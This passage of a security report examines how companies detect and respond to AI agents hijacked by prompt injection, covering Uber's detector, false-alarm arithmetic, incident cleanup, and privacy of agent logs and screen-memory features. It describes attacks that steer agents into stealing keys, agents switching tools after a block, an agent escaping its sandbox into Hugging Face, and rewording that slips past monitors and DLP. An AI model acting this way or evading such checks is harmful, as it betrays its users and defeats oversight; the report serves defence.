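The first pass settled 40.7% of the tasks, at 1.7 cents and 2.3 seconds each. The others cost 2.9 cents and took 29.7 seconds each, so settling a task in the first pass saves much more time than money. The first pass left 59.3% of the tasks unsettled, although only 14% of the tasks in the benchmark are malicious.

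If ordinary sessions cost as much as benchmark tasks, 10,000 a day would cost about $240, which a large company can easily afford. An 18-second delay is acceptable for a system that reviews sessions afterwards, but an employee wouldn't tolerate it before every tool call. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are old models, so newer ones might well improve the results.

### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

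A company may have thousands of harmless sessions for every attack, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that a company has 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is malicious. Its detector catches 67% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions:

- **False alerts:** 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10 a day
- **Correct alerts:** 1 × 0.67 = 0.67 a day
- **Share that are correct:** 0.67 / (10 + 0.67) ≈ 6.3%

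The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless sessions, but only about 1 in 16 of its alerts is for a real attack. It also misses an attack about every three days.

Catching every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real only to 1 in 11. Reducing false alarms to 0.01% of harmless sessions would raise it to about 2 in 5, even if the detector still missed a third of the attacks. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in 15,000.

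The same calculation makes the benchmark results look quite different:

| Detector and test | Attacks caught | Harmless tasks flagged | False alerts a day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 67% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 16 |
| ADR Detector without its first pass, ADR-Bench | 80.5% | 0.77% | 77 | 1 in 97 |
| ADR Detector, AgentDojo | 100% | 5.5% | 545 | 1 in 546 |
| ALRPHFS, ADR-Bench | 40.5% | 13.1% | 1,308 | About 1 in 3,200 |

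These rates come from small benchmarks and wouldn't carry over exactly to a real company, but they do explain why Uber might accept a first pass that misses some attacks. Even two false alarms in 260 tasks would give analysts 77 false alerts a day at the same rate. The complete detector raised no false alarms, but 260 tasks are too few to rule out a rate near 1%.

The example's rate of one attack a day may also be far too high. If a company has one attack a month, the detector still produces 10 false alerts a day, and only about 1 alert in 450 is real.

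Ten false alerts a day would take an analyst two and a half hours if each took 15 minutes, which is manageable. The bigger danger is that the analyst stops expecting to find anything. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports a similar problem with permission prompts. Users approved about 93% of them, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Analysts are trained to be sceptical, but weeks of false alerts could easily have the same effect on them.

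In the ticket case, an alert from both the sequence rule and the comparison with the request is stronger evidence than an alert from either alone, because ordinary sessions are less likely to set off both. If each method wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions and their mistakes were independent, only 0.01% would set off both. The real rate would be higher, because a complicated but harmless session can set off both. Requiring both alerts would also miss every attack that either method misses, so a company might instead use the combination to decide which alerts to read first.

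### What happened in production

Uber's analysts reviewed the sessions that the detector sent them and sorted the alerts into three groups:

| Analysts' verdict | Share | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| True | 34% | Exposed credentials |
| True but not malicious | 17% | Uber's own security testers |
| False | 49% | Complicated sessions, such as analysis of a large code project |

The 49% false alarm figure from production isn't directly comparable to the benchmark result of no false alarms in 260 tasks, because the first is a share of alerts and the second is a share of harmless tasks. If the detector flagged 20 of 10,000 sessions in a day and half of those 20 were harmless, it would have wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless sessions. Li and colleagues don't report the number of alerts, so readers can't calculate the share of harmless production sessions that were flagged.

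Harmless sessions were also harder to classify in production than in the benchmark. Li and colleagues say that many of the false alerts were cautious referrals of complicated sessions that a person then found harmless. An employee's session can cover a large code project, whereas GPT-4 wrote some of the benchmark's harmless tasks as variations on existing ones.

The 34% is much higher than the example's 1 real alert in 16, probably because a "true" alert at Uber usually meant an exposed credential. Employees and agents share passwords by accident much more often than attackers redirect an agent, so this kind of incident has a higher base rate. Li and colleagues say other kinds of attack were exceedingly rare.

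The production results are therefore good evidence that the system finds leaked credentials, but much weaker evidence that it finds redirected agents. Li and colleagues describe it catching attacks at Uber, but those attacks were exercises. The alerts also don't show how many real attacks the detector missed, because analysts reviewed only the sessions it flagged.

The 17% caused by security testers is easier to fix. The detector identified the activity correctly but lacked the context that it was part of someone's job. Li and colleagues conclude that the system needs to take the user's role into account. A company could give testers' alerts a lower priority, but it should still review them, since a tester's agent can also be redirected by an attack.

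### When the detector reads the attacker's text

A detector that uses a language model shares some of the weakness of the agent it monitors. To judge the ticket session, it has to read the ticket, which contains the attacker's text. The attacker can therefore try to influence the detector too, for example by making the theft look like an approved part of the job.

The detector has some advantages over the agent. It reviews the whole session, including what the agent went on to do, and its instructions are to look for attacks. Its lookups also don't give it the employee's access, so an attacker who fools it avoids an alert but gains no new way to steal data.

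Li and colleagues describe these lookups as a source of trustworthy information. That is reasonable for company policy, but less so for source code. If an attacker wrote the MCP server, the attacker also wrote the code and comments that the detector reads to decide whether the server is safe.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may try to influence either pass. They respond by pinning the versions of the prompts and models, controlling changes to them, and rerunning both benchmarks before any update. These are sensible precautions against an update that makes the detector worse without anyone noticing. They do much less against an attacker who adapts, because a pinned version keeps its weaknesses and the benchmarks contain only attacks that someone has already thought of.

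The Explorer is a better answer because it favours attacks that look harmless and checks whether they get past the detector, so it can find some weaknesses before an attacker does. But it runs only before deployment, and Li and colleagues don't report how well the detector withstands attacks aimed directly at it. The perfect score on AgentDojo doesn't measure this, because those attacks target the agent.

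A partial remedy would be for a separate model to judge the session without seeing the untrusted text. It would receive the employee's request and a list of actions, such as "read a private key" and "connected to a new address", but not the ticket. The attacker would then have much less opportunity to influence the judgment, but the model would lose evidence that could explain a harmless action. A sequence rule compares file paths and network addresses without using a language model, so the attacker's text has no model to influence.

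## Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

Stopping the agent in the ticket case keeps it from doing more harm, but if the attacker already has the employee's SSH key, they can use it until someone removes it from every server that accepts it. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor's post, estimates that stopping an agent takes minutes and argues that finding out what it did takes much longer.

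### Responses from mildest to strongest

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one tool call | That action | The session, with the attacker's text still in it |
| Pause and ask the user | Further tool calls until the user answers | Programs the agent has already started |
| End the session | The agent's loop | Background programs, scheduled jobs and changed settings |
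| Disable a plugin or MCP server | Actions through that add-on | The agent's other tools, and any credentials the add-on has copied |
| Revoke tokens | Use of those tokens from any machine | Local programs, and credentials nobody has listed |
| Isolate the device | Its traffic to everything except the EDR console | Local programs, changes already made in the cloud, and stolen credentials used elsewhere |

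The strongest response isn't always the most useful one. In the ticket case, once the key has left the laptop, removing it from the servers stops it from working without interrupting the employee's other work. Isolating the laptop would interrupt that work and leave the key usable.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and to choose measures they can reverse. It also suggests switching the agent to read-only tools and requiring approval for high-impact actions, as a step between refusing one action and ending the session. Maria's agent could then have read the invoices but not emailed them. A responder should still check what "read-only" covers, because a tool that fetches web pages can send data out in the address it requests.

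### Why one refusal may not be enough

Blocking an action doesn't change what the agent is trying to do. The attacker's text stays in the conversation and goes back to the model at the next step, along with the reason for the block. The model may then choose another tool, as Codex did when a sensor blocked its downloads.

Suppose a company's rules block 90% of the ways to carry out a theft, and a redirected agent tries five of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real attempts often resemble one another, so the true chance would probably be lower, but it would still be well above 10%.

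Refusing an action because of a suspected prompt injection should also pause the session. The user can then continue in a new session that doesn't contain the suspicious text, which is safer than telling the agent to ignore it.

### What survives the end of a session

Killing the agent's process doesn't recall an email, close a shared link or cancel a job that the agent has submitted to a cloud service. Scheduled jobs on the laptop also keep running. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, for example, stores the definitions of scheduled tasks in a separate file from the conversations.

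Killing an agent's process also destroys evidence in its memory. AI Investigations (2026), a small site with response guides, recommends revoking the agent's credentials at the services it uses, then suspending the process. A suspended process keeps its memory but can't request another action. Its child processes keep running unless the responder suspends them too.

Changing the employee's password may not stop the agent, because agents often sign in with an API key or an OAuth grant, a permission that lets a program use an account without its password. Reco, a security vendor, warns that these credentials often survive a password reset, and that disabling the account of the person who installed an integration doesn't reliably stop it.

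Even revoking the right token can fail to stop an attacker who has changed something on the laptop. seunghyeonlab's *Claude Code Security Flaw* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a demonstration in which an attacker who had compromised a Claude Code session could resume the attack after the user replaced the tokens. This can happen whenever a changed setting survives, because the next token goes to the same compromised program. Responders should revoke old tokens at once but issue new ones only after they have cleaned the machine.

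### Audit and block modes in Defender

Defender's runtime protection can respond to a suspected injection in two ways. Microsoft describes them as follows:

| | Block mode | Audit mode |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action | Defender stops it | It continues |
| The user | Gets a message in the agent and a Windows notification | Carries on working |
| The alert | Low to Critical, depending on the risk | Informational |

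Microsoft advises companies to start with audit mode so that they can check the detections without interrupting anyone. After reviewing the detections on a few devices, a company extends audit mode to more devices, then turns on blocking for the groups where the alerts have proved accurate.

A wrong block can force the user to do more than repeat one step. If a security engineer pastes a suspicious email into Claude Code and asks for an analysis, Defender may reject the whole request. Microsoft says the message explains what Defender blocked and why. But *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* shows a test where the only reason given is "detected security concerns in your prompt", so the engineer would have to guess which words to remove. A block in the middle of a task can also leave some files changed and others not. Users who are often blocked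 by mistake may switch to an agent that Defender doesn't inspect.

Microsoft rates audit-mode alerts Informational so that analysts can review them without treating them as active threats. That suits false alarms, but when a detection is correct, Defender has let the attack continue and given the alert its lowest rating. A company in audit mode should therefore have someone read these alerts every day. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, by pisinger, has a good list of what to establish, including what content reached the agent, which tool call was about to happen, and whether any process, file or network activity followed.

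### A tunnel on a developer's Mac

The Claude Code session that Elastic investigated in July 2026 shows how much can remain after an agent stops. Elastic's analysts found it in two ways, through the poor reputation of a domain that the agent's processes had contacted, and through a group of alerts about behaviour on the same Mac. They then worked backwards and found several days of earlier activity:

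| Date | What the sensor recorded |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Alerts about tunnel and VPN programs, which it classed as malicious files |
| 21 July | A Python script contacting an analytics service, and `cat`, an ordinary file utility, touching Claude Code's stored memory |
| 22 July | A sharp rise in the number of programs started by agents |
| 23 July | The session that set up the tunnel |

Commercial VPN programs often set off such alerts, and the analytics script appeared to retrieve data, not send it out. Neither event proves that an attack began on 20 July.

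Elastic reconstructed the session on 23 July, which ran with permission prompts bypassed, in stages:

1. **Login.** A shell below Claude Code checked a login page at a public tunnel address until the page responded. It then sent a username and password and retrieved figures on spending.
2. **Publication.** The session started Cloudflare's tunnel program, which made a service on the Mac reachable from the internet. The sensor also flagged ngrok, another tunnel program, in the project folder.
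3. **Persistence.** The session installed LaunchAgents, the files that tell macOS to start programs for a user automatically. Their names referred to a server, several tunnels and the watchdog that checked the public link.

The LaunchAgents would remain after the session ended, unlike the shells and temporary files. Some of the ngrok activity later appeared under launchd, the macOS process that runs LaunchAgents. Closing Claude Code could therefore have left the Mac reachable from the internet, with nothing in the process tree to connect the tunnel to an AI agent.

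Killing the tunnel program alone wouldn't have worked either, because a LaunchAgent can restart a program that stops. A responder would have had to unload the LaunchAgents, stop the programs they had started, delete the files and then change the exposed password. Elastic doesn't describe what the Mac's owner did.

Elastic did not establish that the activity was malicious. The repeated checks resembled malware contacting its operator, and the script contained a status message in Russian. But the message meant "check", and the session used well-known tunnel services to reach what looked like a private dashboard. A developer who wanted to see advertising costs from another device could have produced the same record.

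Elastic's account relies on endpoint telemetry and doesn't include the user's request. If the session log contained "make my dashboard available from my phone", the innocent explanation would be much more likely. Kovrr points out that agent incidents often have no attacker, and a responder can close the tunnel before knowing who wanted it.

### Investigation and cleanup

An investigator can follow the same order whether or not there turns out to be an attacker:

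1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the session log before the agent restarts, updates or overwrites it. AI Investigations recommends starting with the live session and the process's memory, then collecting local files, the model provider's logs and the records kept by tools.
2. **Find the content that changed the agent's course.** Start with the first action that the user's request doesn't explain, and read backwards.
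3. **List everything the agent touched.** Include files, scheduled jobs, credentials, and messages it sent or changed.
4. **Remove altered instructions.** Check instruction files, agent settings, skills and stored memory.
5. **Replace exposed credentials.** Issue them only to a clean machine.
6. **Check other machines.** Look for the same file, message, package or MCP server.

AI Investigations also advises against asking the agent to explain its actions early in an investigation. The model would generate a new answer from the same conversation, which may include the attacker's passage, and that answer would add to the log the investigator is trying to preserve.

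#### Finding the content

Gruber and Hilgert identified the traces OpenClaw leaves behind by copying a virtual machine's disk before and after each action and comparing the copies. The session transcripts were the richest source because they recorded the conversation, the model's reasoning and the tool calls together. OpenClaw also keeps older copies of its configuration, which can help date a change. Its runtime logs are in the system's temporary folder, so an investigator should copy them early.

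If the agent behaves well when given the suspicious document a second time, the document may still have caused the original incident. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the same input need not produce the same traces, because the model helps determine each step.

The search is much harder when the log leaves out the content. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research application, GPT-Researcher, that gave a wrong answer because someone had poisoned a document in its knowledge base. From the log, the analyst could trace the cause to the knowledge base, but not to the step in the code that had loaded the document. Of the 1,895 function calls that might have brought in outside content, the log ruled out only 377, leaving 1,518 to inspect by hand.

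Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups such calls by the kind of source they read, so an analyst can request only those that read a knowledge base. It led to the right call in all eight of their test incidents. However, it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, not agents like OpenClaw, whose model chooses what to do next. For those agents, an investigator needs a log that includes tool results. In the ticket case, that log would contain the hidden passage, while a log of tool names would show only that the agent had fetched a ticket.

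#### Deciding how far the damage extends

Practical DevSecOps, a training company, recommends counting everything the agent could reach through its tools, not just what it is known to have accessed. This is safer when logs are incomplete, but it could mean replacing every credential on an administrator's laptop. One compromise is to keep separate lists of confirmed and possible access, and to replace the most powerful credentials on both.

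The lists should include the tokens that the agent's own tools use. In a related case on another machine, Elastic found a Cursor session trying to extract MCP server tokens from the Mac's keychain, but endpoint controls blocked the attempt. The list for the tunnel case would also include the dashboard password, because it appeared in a command line that the sensor recorded.

#### Removing every copy

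An attacker's instruction can exist in more than one place. OpenClaw stores memories in text files and keeps pieces of text in a search database, so deleting a sentence from the file may leave a copy that the agent can still retrieve. In the Downloads-folder case, deleting the planted AGENTS.md would have left the entry that Codex had added to its settings. Restoring all the affected data from a copy made before the incident is safer than asking the agent to undo the changes.

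Searching other machines has the same problem. A file's cryptographic fingerprint matches only exact copies, so changing one character defeats it. Searching for the package name or network address that the instruction used can find altered versions. Microsoft's agent inventory can show which other laptops have the same MCP server. If the instruction arrived weeks earlier, the investigator also needs records from that time. Microsoft announced a preview in November 2026 that keeps Defender data for 90 days.

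### What XDR has to coordinate

In the ticket case, no single product can handle the whole response. The EDR team can stop the agent on the laptop, but the key still works on the company's servers, the passage remains in the issue tracker, and the email that created the ticket may have gone to other mailboxes. If responders isolate the laptop but leave the ticket in place, the next employee who asks for a summary could start the attack again.

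XDR should therefore connect actions as well as alerts, so that one incident leads to suspending the agent, withdrawing the key, quarantining the ticket and email, and searching for other agents that have read them. It should also connect the records. Reco notes that an application's audit log can look the same whether an agent or someone with a stolen token performed an action, so responders may have to act before they know which it was.

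Revoking an agent's access is less disruptive when the agent has its own identity. Microsoft said in November 2026 that new controls would let security teams restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee's own access. It was also giving identities to agents from connected platforms, such as those of Salesforce and Amazon, so that companies could revoke the agents' access. It expected to finish in December. If a coding agent uses the employee's own account, revoking its access is likely to interrupt the employee too.

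### Tracing an agent to its owner

A company may first learn of a redirected agent from an outsider that the agent has harmed, and that outsider has little evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the affected service has the agent's requests and network addresses, the model provider has the session and the customer's account, and neither can easily match its records to the other's.

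They cite a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. The source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection deliberately:

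1. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive marker, such as an invented reference number, in content that the agent is about to read.
2. The investigator notes when the agent reads it.
3. The model provider searches its logs from around that time for the marker.
4. The provider identifies the matching session and account, and can warn the customer or suspend the agent.

An exact marker is enough to find a redirected agent, because its owner isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every reference code the researchers put in a conversation. Markers placed on web pages sometimes didn't reach the model, because agents often shorten pages before the model reads them.

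An owner who wants to hide can have another program reword everything the agent reads. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of properties that survive rewording, such as a message's topic and tone. When they planted five properties in a conversation and counted any three as a match, the search found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. Generic rewording reduced the detection rate to 83.1%. An adversary who knew the full list of possible properties and rewrote each one they found reduced it to 19.2%.

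Even at a false match rate of 1.5%, a large provider with 10,000 other conversations active at the time would match about 150 of them by mistake. A stricter setting, with nine properties and a match on six, would reduce that to about 20 but miss a fifth of the marked conversations. Someone should therefore investigate the matches before any account is suspended.

The researchers tested the method on synthetic conversations, public web pages and their own hacking exercises, but not on a provider's real logs. The method needs the provider's cooperation, and it can't trace a model that the owner runs on their own computers.

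The investigator normally has to reach the agent while it is still working. However, any text the agent has read can serve as a marker if it is long and unique enough. A service that gave the agent a unique order number might therefore be able to trace it afterwards, if the provider still has the logs. If a company's employees all use one account with the provider, a match in those logs would identify only the company, which would then have to find the laptop from its own session logs.

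## Protecting screen captures, summaries and session logs

Session logs help a company trace a redirected agent, but they also contain much of what a thief would look for. A log with tool results can include the text of every file the agent read, so an intruder who copies the log gets that text without searching the disk. Screen captures, meeting transcripts and an assistant's stored memories carry a similar risk, and often record much more of the user's day than a single task.

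### Microsoft Recall from 2024 to 2026

Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search the screenshots. According to Voss, a blogger who compiled a timeline of the feature, Microsoft announced it in May 2024 with recording on by default and most of the data unencrypted. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that any application on the machine could have extracted Recall's database. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool that did so, and Microsoft withdrew Recall in June, before its planned launch.

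The trade publication SecurityWeek describes the main changes in the redesign:

- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and the user can remove it completely.
- Recall encrypts the snapshots and their search index. A security chip protects the keys, which work only with the user's Windows Hello sign-in, such as a face or fingerprint.
- The services that handle snapshots run in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of Windows.

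The new version reached testers in November 2024. In April 2025 Microsoft released it for Copilot+ PCs, its category of computers with a chip for running AI models.

In spring 2026, Hagenah showed that a program could still obtain the snapshots after the enclave had decrypted them. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that the method needs only the logged-in user's rights and works once the user has signed in through Windows Hello. Microsoft replied that the behavior is within Recall's documented security design.

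Microsoft's reply is fair but incomplete. The encryption should still protect the snapshots if a laptop is stolen while switched off, and malware running under the user's account can read the user's files anyway. But Recall's snapshots can also show messages the user has since deleted and documents that were only ever on a server. The redesign therefore protects least against malware running under the user's account, so a company that allows Recall still relies on EDR to catch that malware.

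Under 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in September 2026, according to the BL:UF. Microsoft seems unsure what to do with the feature. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes a test app that saves only the items a user chooses. Microsoft hasn't announced the app or confirmed any connection with Recall. In November, *Windows 11* (2026), a German news item, reported that Microsoft apparently plans to roll Recall out more widely after some changes.

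An app like Pantheon would store much less than Recall, but the tested version includes an MCP server that could let agents such as Claude and Cursor read the saved items. A redirected agent could then search those items without having to get past any encryption.

### OpenAI's Chronicle and Computer History

OpenAI also redesigned a screen-recording feature after its first version. Chronicle, a preview for Codex on the Mac, turned screen captures into memories, which are notes Codex can read in later sessions. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the feature deleted images older than six hours while it was running, but the memories stayed on the Mac as unencrypted text.

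On 13 August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between applications. It takes no screenshots and doesn't record sound. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* points out that it also reads the text on the screen, so the new record isn't necessarily less revealing than the old one. It works as follows:

1. **Capture.** The ChatGPT app writes the events to temporary files on the Mac and keeps them for up to 48 hours.
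2. **Summary.** OpenAI's servers process the events and turn them into memories. OpenAI says it doesn't keep the events afterwards unless the law requires it, and doesn't train models on them.
3. **Storage.** The memories go into plain text files on the Mac. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* reports that they stay there until someone deletes them.
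4. **Use.** When a later chat draws on a memory, its text goes back to OpenAI as part of that chat. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* notes that OpenAI may train on the chat, depending on the user's settings.

The 48-hour limit therefore covers only the raw events. Suppose a user types a password on Monday in an application that Computer History monitors. The event is gone by Wednesday, but if the summary included the password, the memory file will keep it indefinitely. Vaughan (2026), in *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline*, expects the summarising step to filter out such secrets but still lists typed keys and passwords among the risks.

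A memory can also carry an attack from one session to another. If a web page contains a hidden instruction and the summary repeats it, Codex may read the instruction days after the user closed the page. OpenAI warns that Computer History increases the risk of prompt injection. Vaughan adds that the command-line version of Codex reads the same memories without asking for separate permission, so text from a browser can reach an agent that runs commands.

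Computer History is off by default, and in a company workspace an administrator has to allow it before employees can turn it on. It excludes private browsing, and users can limit it to certain applications and websites. OpenAI doesn't offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A company that allows it should probably start with a short list of permitted applications, because a list of forbidden ones won't cover sensitive applications that someone installs later.

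### Where the copies are

| Store | Where it is | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall snapshots and their index | The laptop, encrypted | The user, and malware under the user's account after a Windows Hello sign-in | Until the user deletes them or their storage allowance fills up | Pictures of most of what the user looked at |
| Computer History memories | The Mac, in plain text | Any program under the user's account | Until someone deletes them | An outline of the user's work, possibly with secrets |
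| Screenshots in a ChatGPT chat | OpenAI's servers | Anyone who gets into the account | As long as the chat's retention rules allow | Whatever was in the window |
| Meeting recordings and transcripts | Usually the meeting service's servers | Participants and anyone they share with | Depends on the service's settings | The words of people inside and outside the company |
| The agent's session log | The user's home folder, often in plain text | Programs under the user's account | Depends on the agent | Prompts, file contents and command output |
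| The company's copy of session logs | A central server | Authorised security staff | 13 months at Uber | The same material for thousands of employees |

A user can copy the contents of a window to the cloud by pressing two keys. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes Appshots, which attach an image of the front window to a chat, along with any text the application makes available. OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* explains that OpenAI stores screenshots from chats in the cloud, under the same rules as any other uploaded file.

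Deleting stored memory can take several steps. If a ChatGPT user turns off the setting that lets it refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT derived from those chats for deletion within 30 days. The chats remain, and so do memories that ChatGPT saved separately.

A search index needs as much protection as the material it covers, because an index that finds text by meaning often stores pieces of that text, as OpenClaw's does.

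Meeting records are especially hard to control because any participant can run a recorder, and the others may work for different companies. Even without microphone access, an assistant can record captions, chat messages and shared slides. OpenAI told users of Chronicle to pause it before meetings and not to record other people without their consent.

A sensor can protect an agent's memory folder and session log better than ordinary documents because few programs need to open them. A company can record reads of only those files and raise an alert when any program except the agent, the backup program or the company's own collector opens them. This rule would catch a password stealer that copies the session log, but not a redirected agent that reads its own memories.

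### Why a summary escapes data-loss tools

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks outgoing files and messages for information that should stay inside a company. It commonly looks for keywords, for labels such as "Confidential" and for passages copied from protected documents. These checks work only if the outgoing file or message still contains part of the original. Canale and Soulis cite security researchers who warn that agents can become hidden leak channels that bypass traditional DLP.

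Suppose that a confidential memo contains the sentence "Project Heron: we will buy Norvik for $42.5 million on 14 March". The DLP software looks for the project's name and for any run of three words from the memo. Real products would normally use longer runs, but the principle is the same. The sentence has 12 words and therefore 10 such runs:

| Outgoing text | Matching runs | Project name found? |
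|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| A copy with "buy" changed to "acquire" | 7 of 10 | Yes |
| "The company is taking over its Norwegian valve supplier in mid-March for just over forty million dollars" | 0 of 10 | No |

The last version reveals the deal without triggering either check. The memo's label doesn't help, because the agent has written new text in a new message. This can happen without anyone trying to avoid detection, since people ask a summarising assistant to reword text.

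A language model could compare the meaning of outgoing text with that of the memo. It would probably catch this summary, but it would have to read every message, and it might also stop an employee from forwarding a newspaper article about the same deal.

A simpler approach is for the company to treat everything the agent writes in a session as confidential if the session opened a confidential file. This works however the agent words the summary, but it also marks a lunch invitation drafted ten minutes later as confidential. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent write freely and ask the user to confirm only when a message from such a session is going to someone outside the company.

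### Leaked credentials at Uber

Credentials are much easier to detect than the contents of a memo, because a key works only if it is copied exactly. Li and colleagues report that Uber's system found hundreds of serious credential exposures in 26 categories. In every case, the credentials had accidentally left the company's network.

Uber had the responsible teams replace the credentials, but analysts soon received more alerts than they could review, and the alerts often came after the leak. Uber therefore added its check on each prompt, which can block the prompt before it is sent.

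Searching for known patterns works because many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length. For the check's other test, whether a string looks random, a common measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up, and the sum runs over these characters. The word `password` scores 2.75 bits per character, while a key made of 16 distinct characters scores 4. A threshold between the two would flag the key but not the word.

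An entropy scan can flag a file's cryptographic hash, which looks as random as a key but usually isn't secret, and miss a password such as `bella2019`, which scores only 2.9. It therefore works better for computer-generated keys than for passwords people choose.

Of the 212 credentials the check flagged, 206 were genuine, a precision of 97.2%. The six mistakes came from hundreds of thousands of sessions, so blocking flagged prompts is unlikely to annoy many people. But precision doesn't show how many credentials the check missed. If the prompts contained 250 genuine credentials, it caught 82% of them, but if they contained 1,000, it caught only 21%.

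Credentials can also reach the model without appearing in a prompt. Elastic found that agents constantly read `.env` files, where programs keep their connection settings. The file's contents enter the conversation as a tool result, after the user's prompt has passed the scan. A company would need to check tool results too, or block agents from reading these files.

Pattern matching works for credentials because they usually have a recognizable format. The sentence about Norvik has no such format, and whether it is secret depends on who will receive it and whether the company has already announced the deal. Adding more patterns therefore wouldn't help much.

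### The monitor's own copy

A company that compares an agent's actions with the user's request has to record the request, and employees sometimes make personal requests. Someone might ask an agent to improve a letter to a doctor or help them prepare for an interview with a competitor. If the agent reads email, the record can also include messages from people who have never used the agent.

Employees may also misjudge who can read their conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) describe a feature that lets members of a company workspace lock a chat with a PIN. The locked chat disappears from the user's ordinary history and search but stays in the logs the organisation can retrieve.

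A central archive also makes a single theft much more damaging. At 10,000 sessions a day, 13 months of records at Uber would cover about 4 million sessions, which an intruder would otherwise have to collect from thousands of laptops.

Uber, Elastic, and Canale and Soulis made quite different choices about what to keep:

| | Uber's ADR | Elastic's hook script | Agent Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect attacks and leaks | Record what agents did | Find unapproved agents |
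| Prompts and model output | Recorded, with secrets removed where possible | Left out | Left out |
| Agent's actions | Tool calls with arguments and results | Commands, file paths and tool names | Left out, apart from signs that an agent is active |
| Who can read the records | Security staff who need them | The small team that runs the system | The company decides |
| How long they last | 13 months | 30 days on the laptop, longer on the server | The company decides |
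| Step taken for employees | Legal, privacy and risk review before deployment | An internal page, published before deployment, on what Elastic collects and why | A notice on the screen that the user must acknowledge |

Uber also encrypts the records in transit to the server and stores them in a system that can be audited. Its safeguards are sensible for such a large collection. However, automatic redaction has the same limits as any other search for secrets. It can remove an access key from a prompt, but it is unlikely to recognise a sentence about someone's illness as private.

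Elastic's choice avoids most of that problem, but commands can contain secrets too, like the dashboard password in the tunnel case. The published script also stores the original hook event in a field called `raw`. If Cursor includes file text or command output in an event, that field could contain the content Elastic says it leaves out, so a company that copies the script should check the field first.

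Agent Detector collects the least because it records only that an agent is present, not what the agent did. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that even this can become intrusive, because hourly findings for one user add up to a timeline of when that person works with an agent. They also advise treating a list of the tools found on each laptop as personal data, since a laptop usually belongs to one person.

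The notice is a good idea because it tells employees about the monitoring and the company's policy while they are using an agent. But it reappears at every scan as long as the agent remains, even an approved one, so people may soon stop reading it. Canale and Soulis suggest showing it less often once a user has acknowledged the current text.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, a company that monitors employees' agents has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Canale and Soulis pick out four requirements:

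- **A legal basis (Article 6).** A private company can normally rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent is a poor basis, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so clicking on a notice shows only that the company informed them.
- **Data minimisation (Article 5).** The data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.
- **Information (Article 13).** The company must tell employees about the collection when it obtains the data.
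- **An impact assessment (Article 35).** The company must assess necessity and proportionality in advance if the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights. Canale and Soulis think a company should assume this applies to a sensor that runs every hour on every laptop.

National employment law can add further requirements. In France, an employer can't collect personal information about employees with a device they didn't know about beforehand. A company with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult its works council before introducing a means of monitoring them. The Labour Code requires any restriction of employees' rights to be justified by the work and proportionate to its aim. France's data-protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would do.

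Canale and Soulis conclude that these rules favour designs like theirs, which identify tools without recording activity. That is convincing for an inventory, because finding an agent doesn't require reading anyone's prompts, but less so for detecting redirected agents, where the prompt may be the only evidence that an action was wrong. A company could argue that it needs to record prompts for that purpose, but it would still have to justify how long it keeps them and who can read them. It would also find it hard to justify using the same records to measure how hard someone works.

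### How much to record

Elastic acknowledges that its logs don't show intent, but argues that an incident responder ultimately needs the actions. The actions are enough when an agent opens a tunnel or installs a startup job. But the email from Maria's agent looks wrong only when compared with her request for a total, and cases like hers are the strongest reason to record prompts.

A company that records less exposes less if its records are stolen, and can more easily justify its monitoring to employees and regulators. It may also get better coverage. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents pushes employees towards personal devices, and recording every conversation could do the same. Some of Elastic's hooks already miss anyone who uses Cursor with a personal login.

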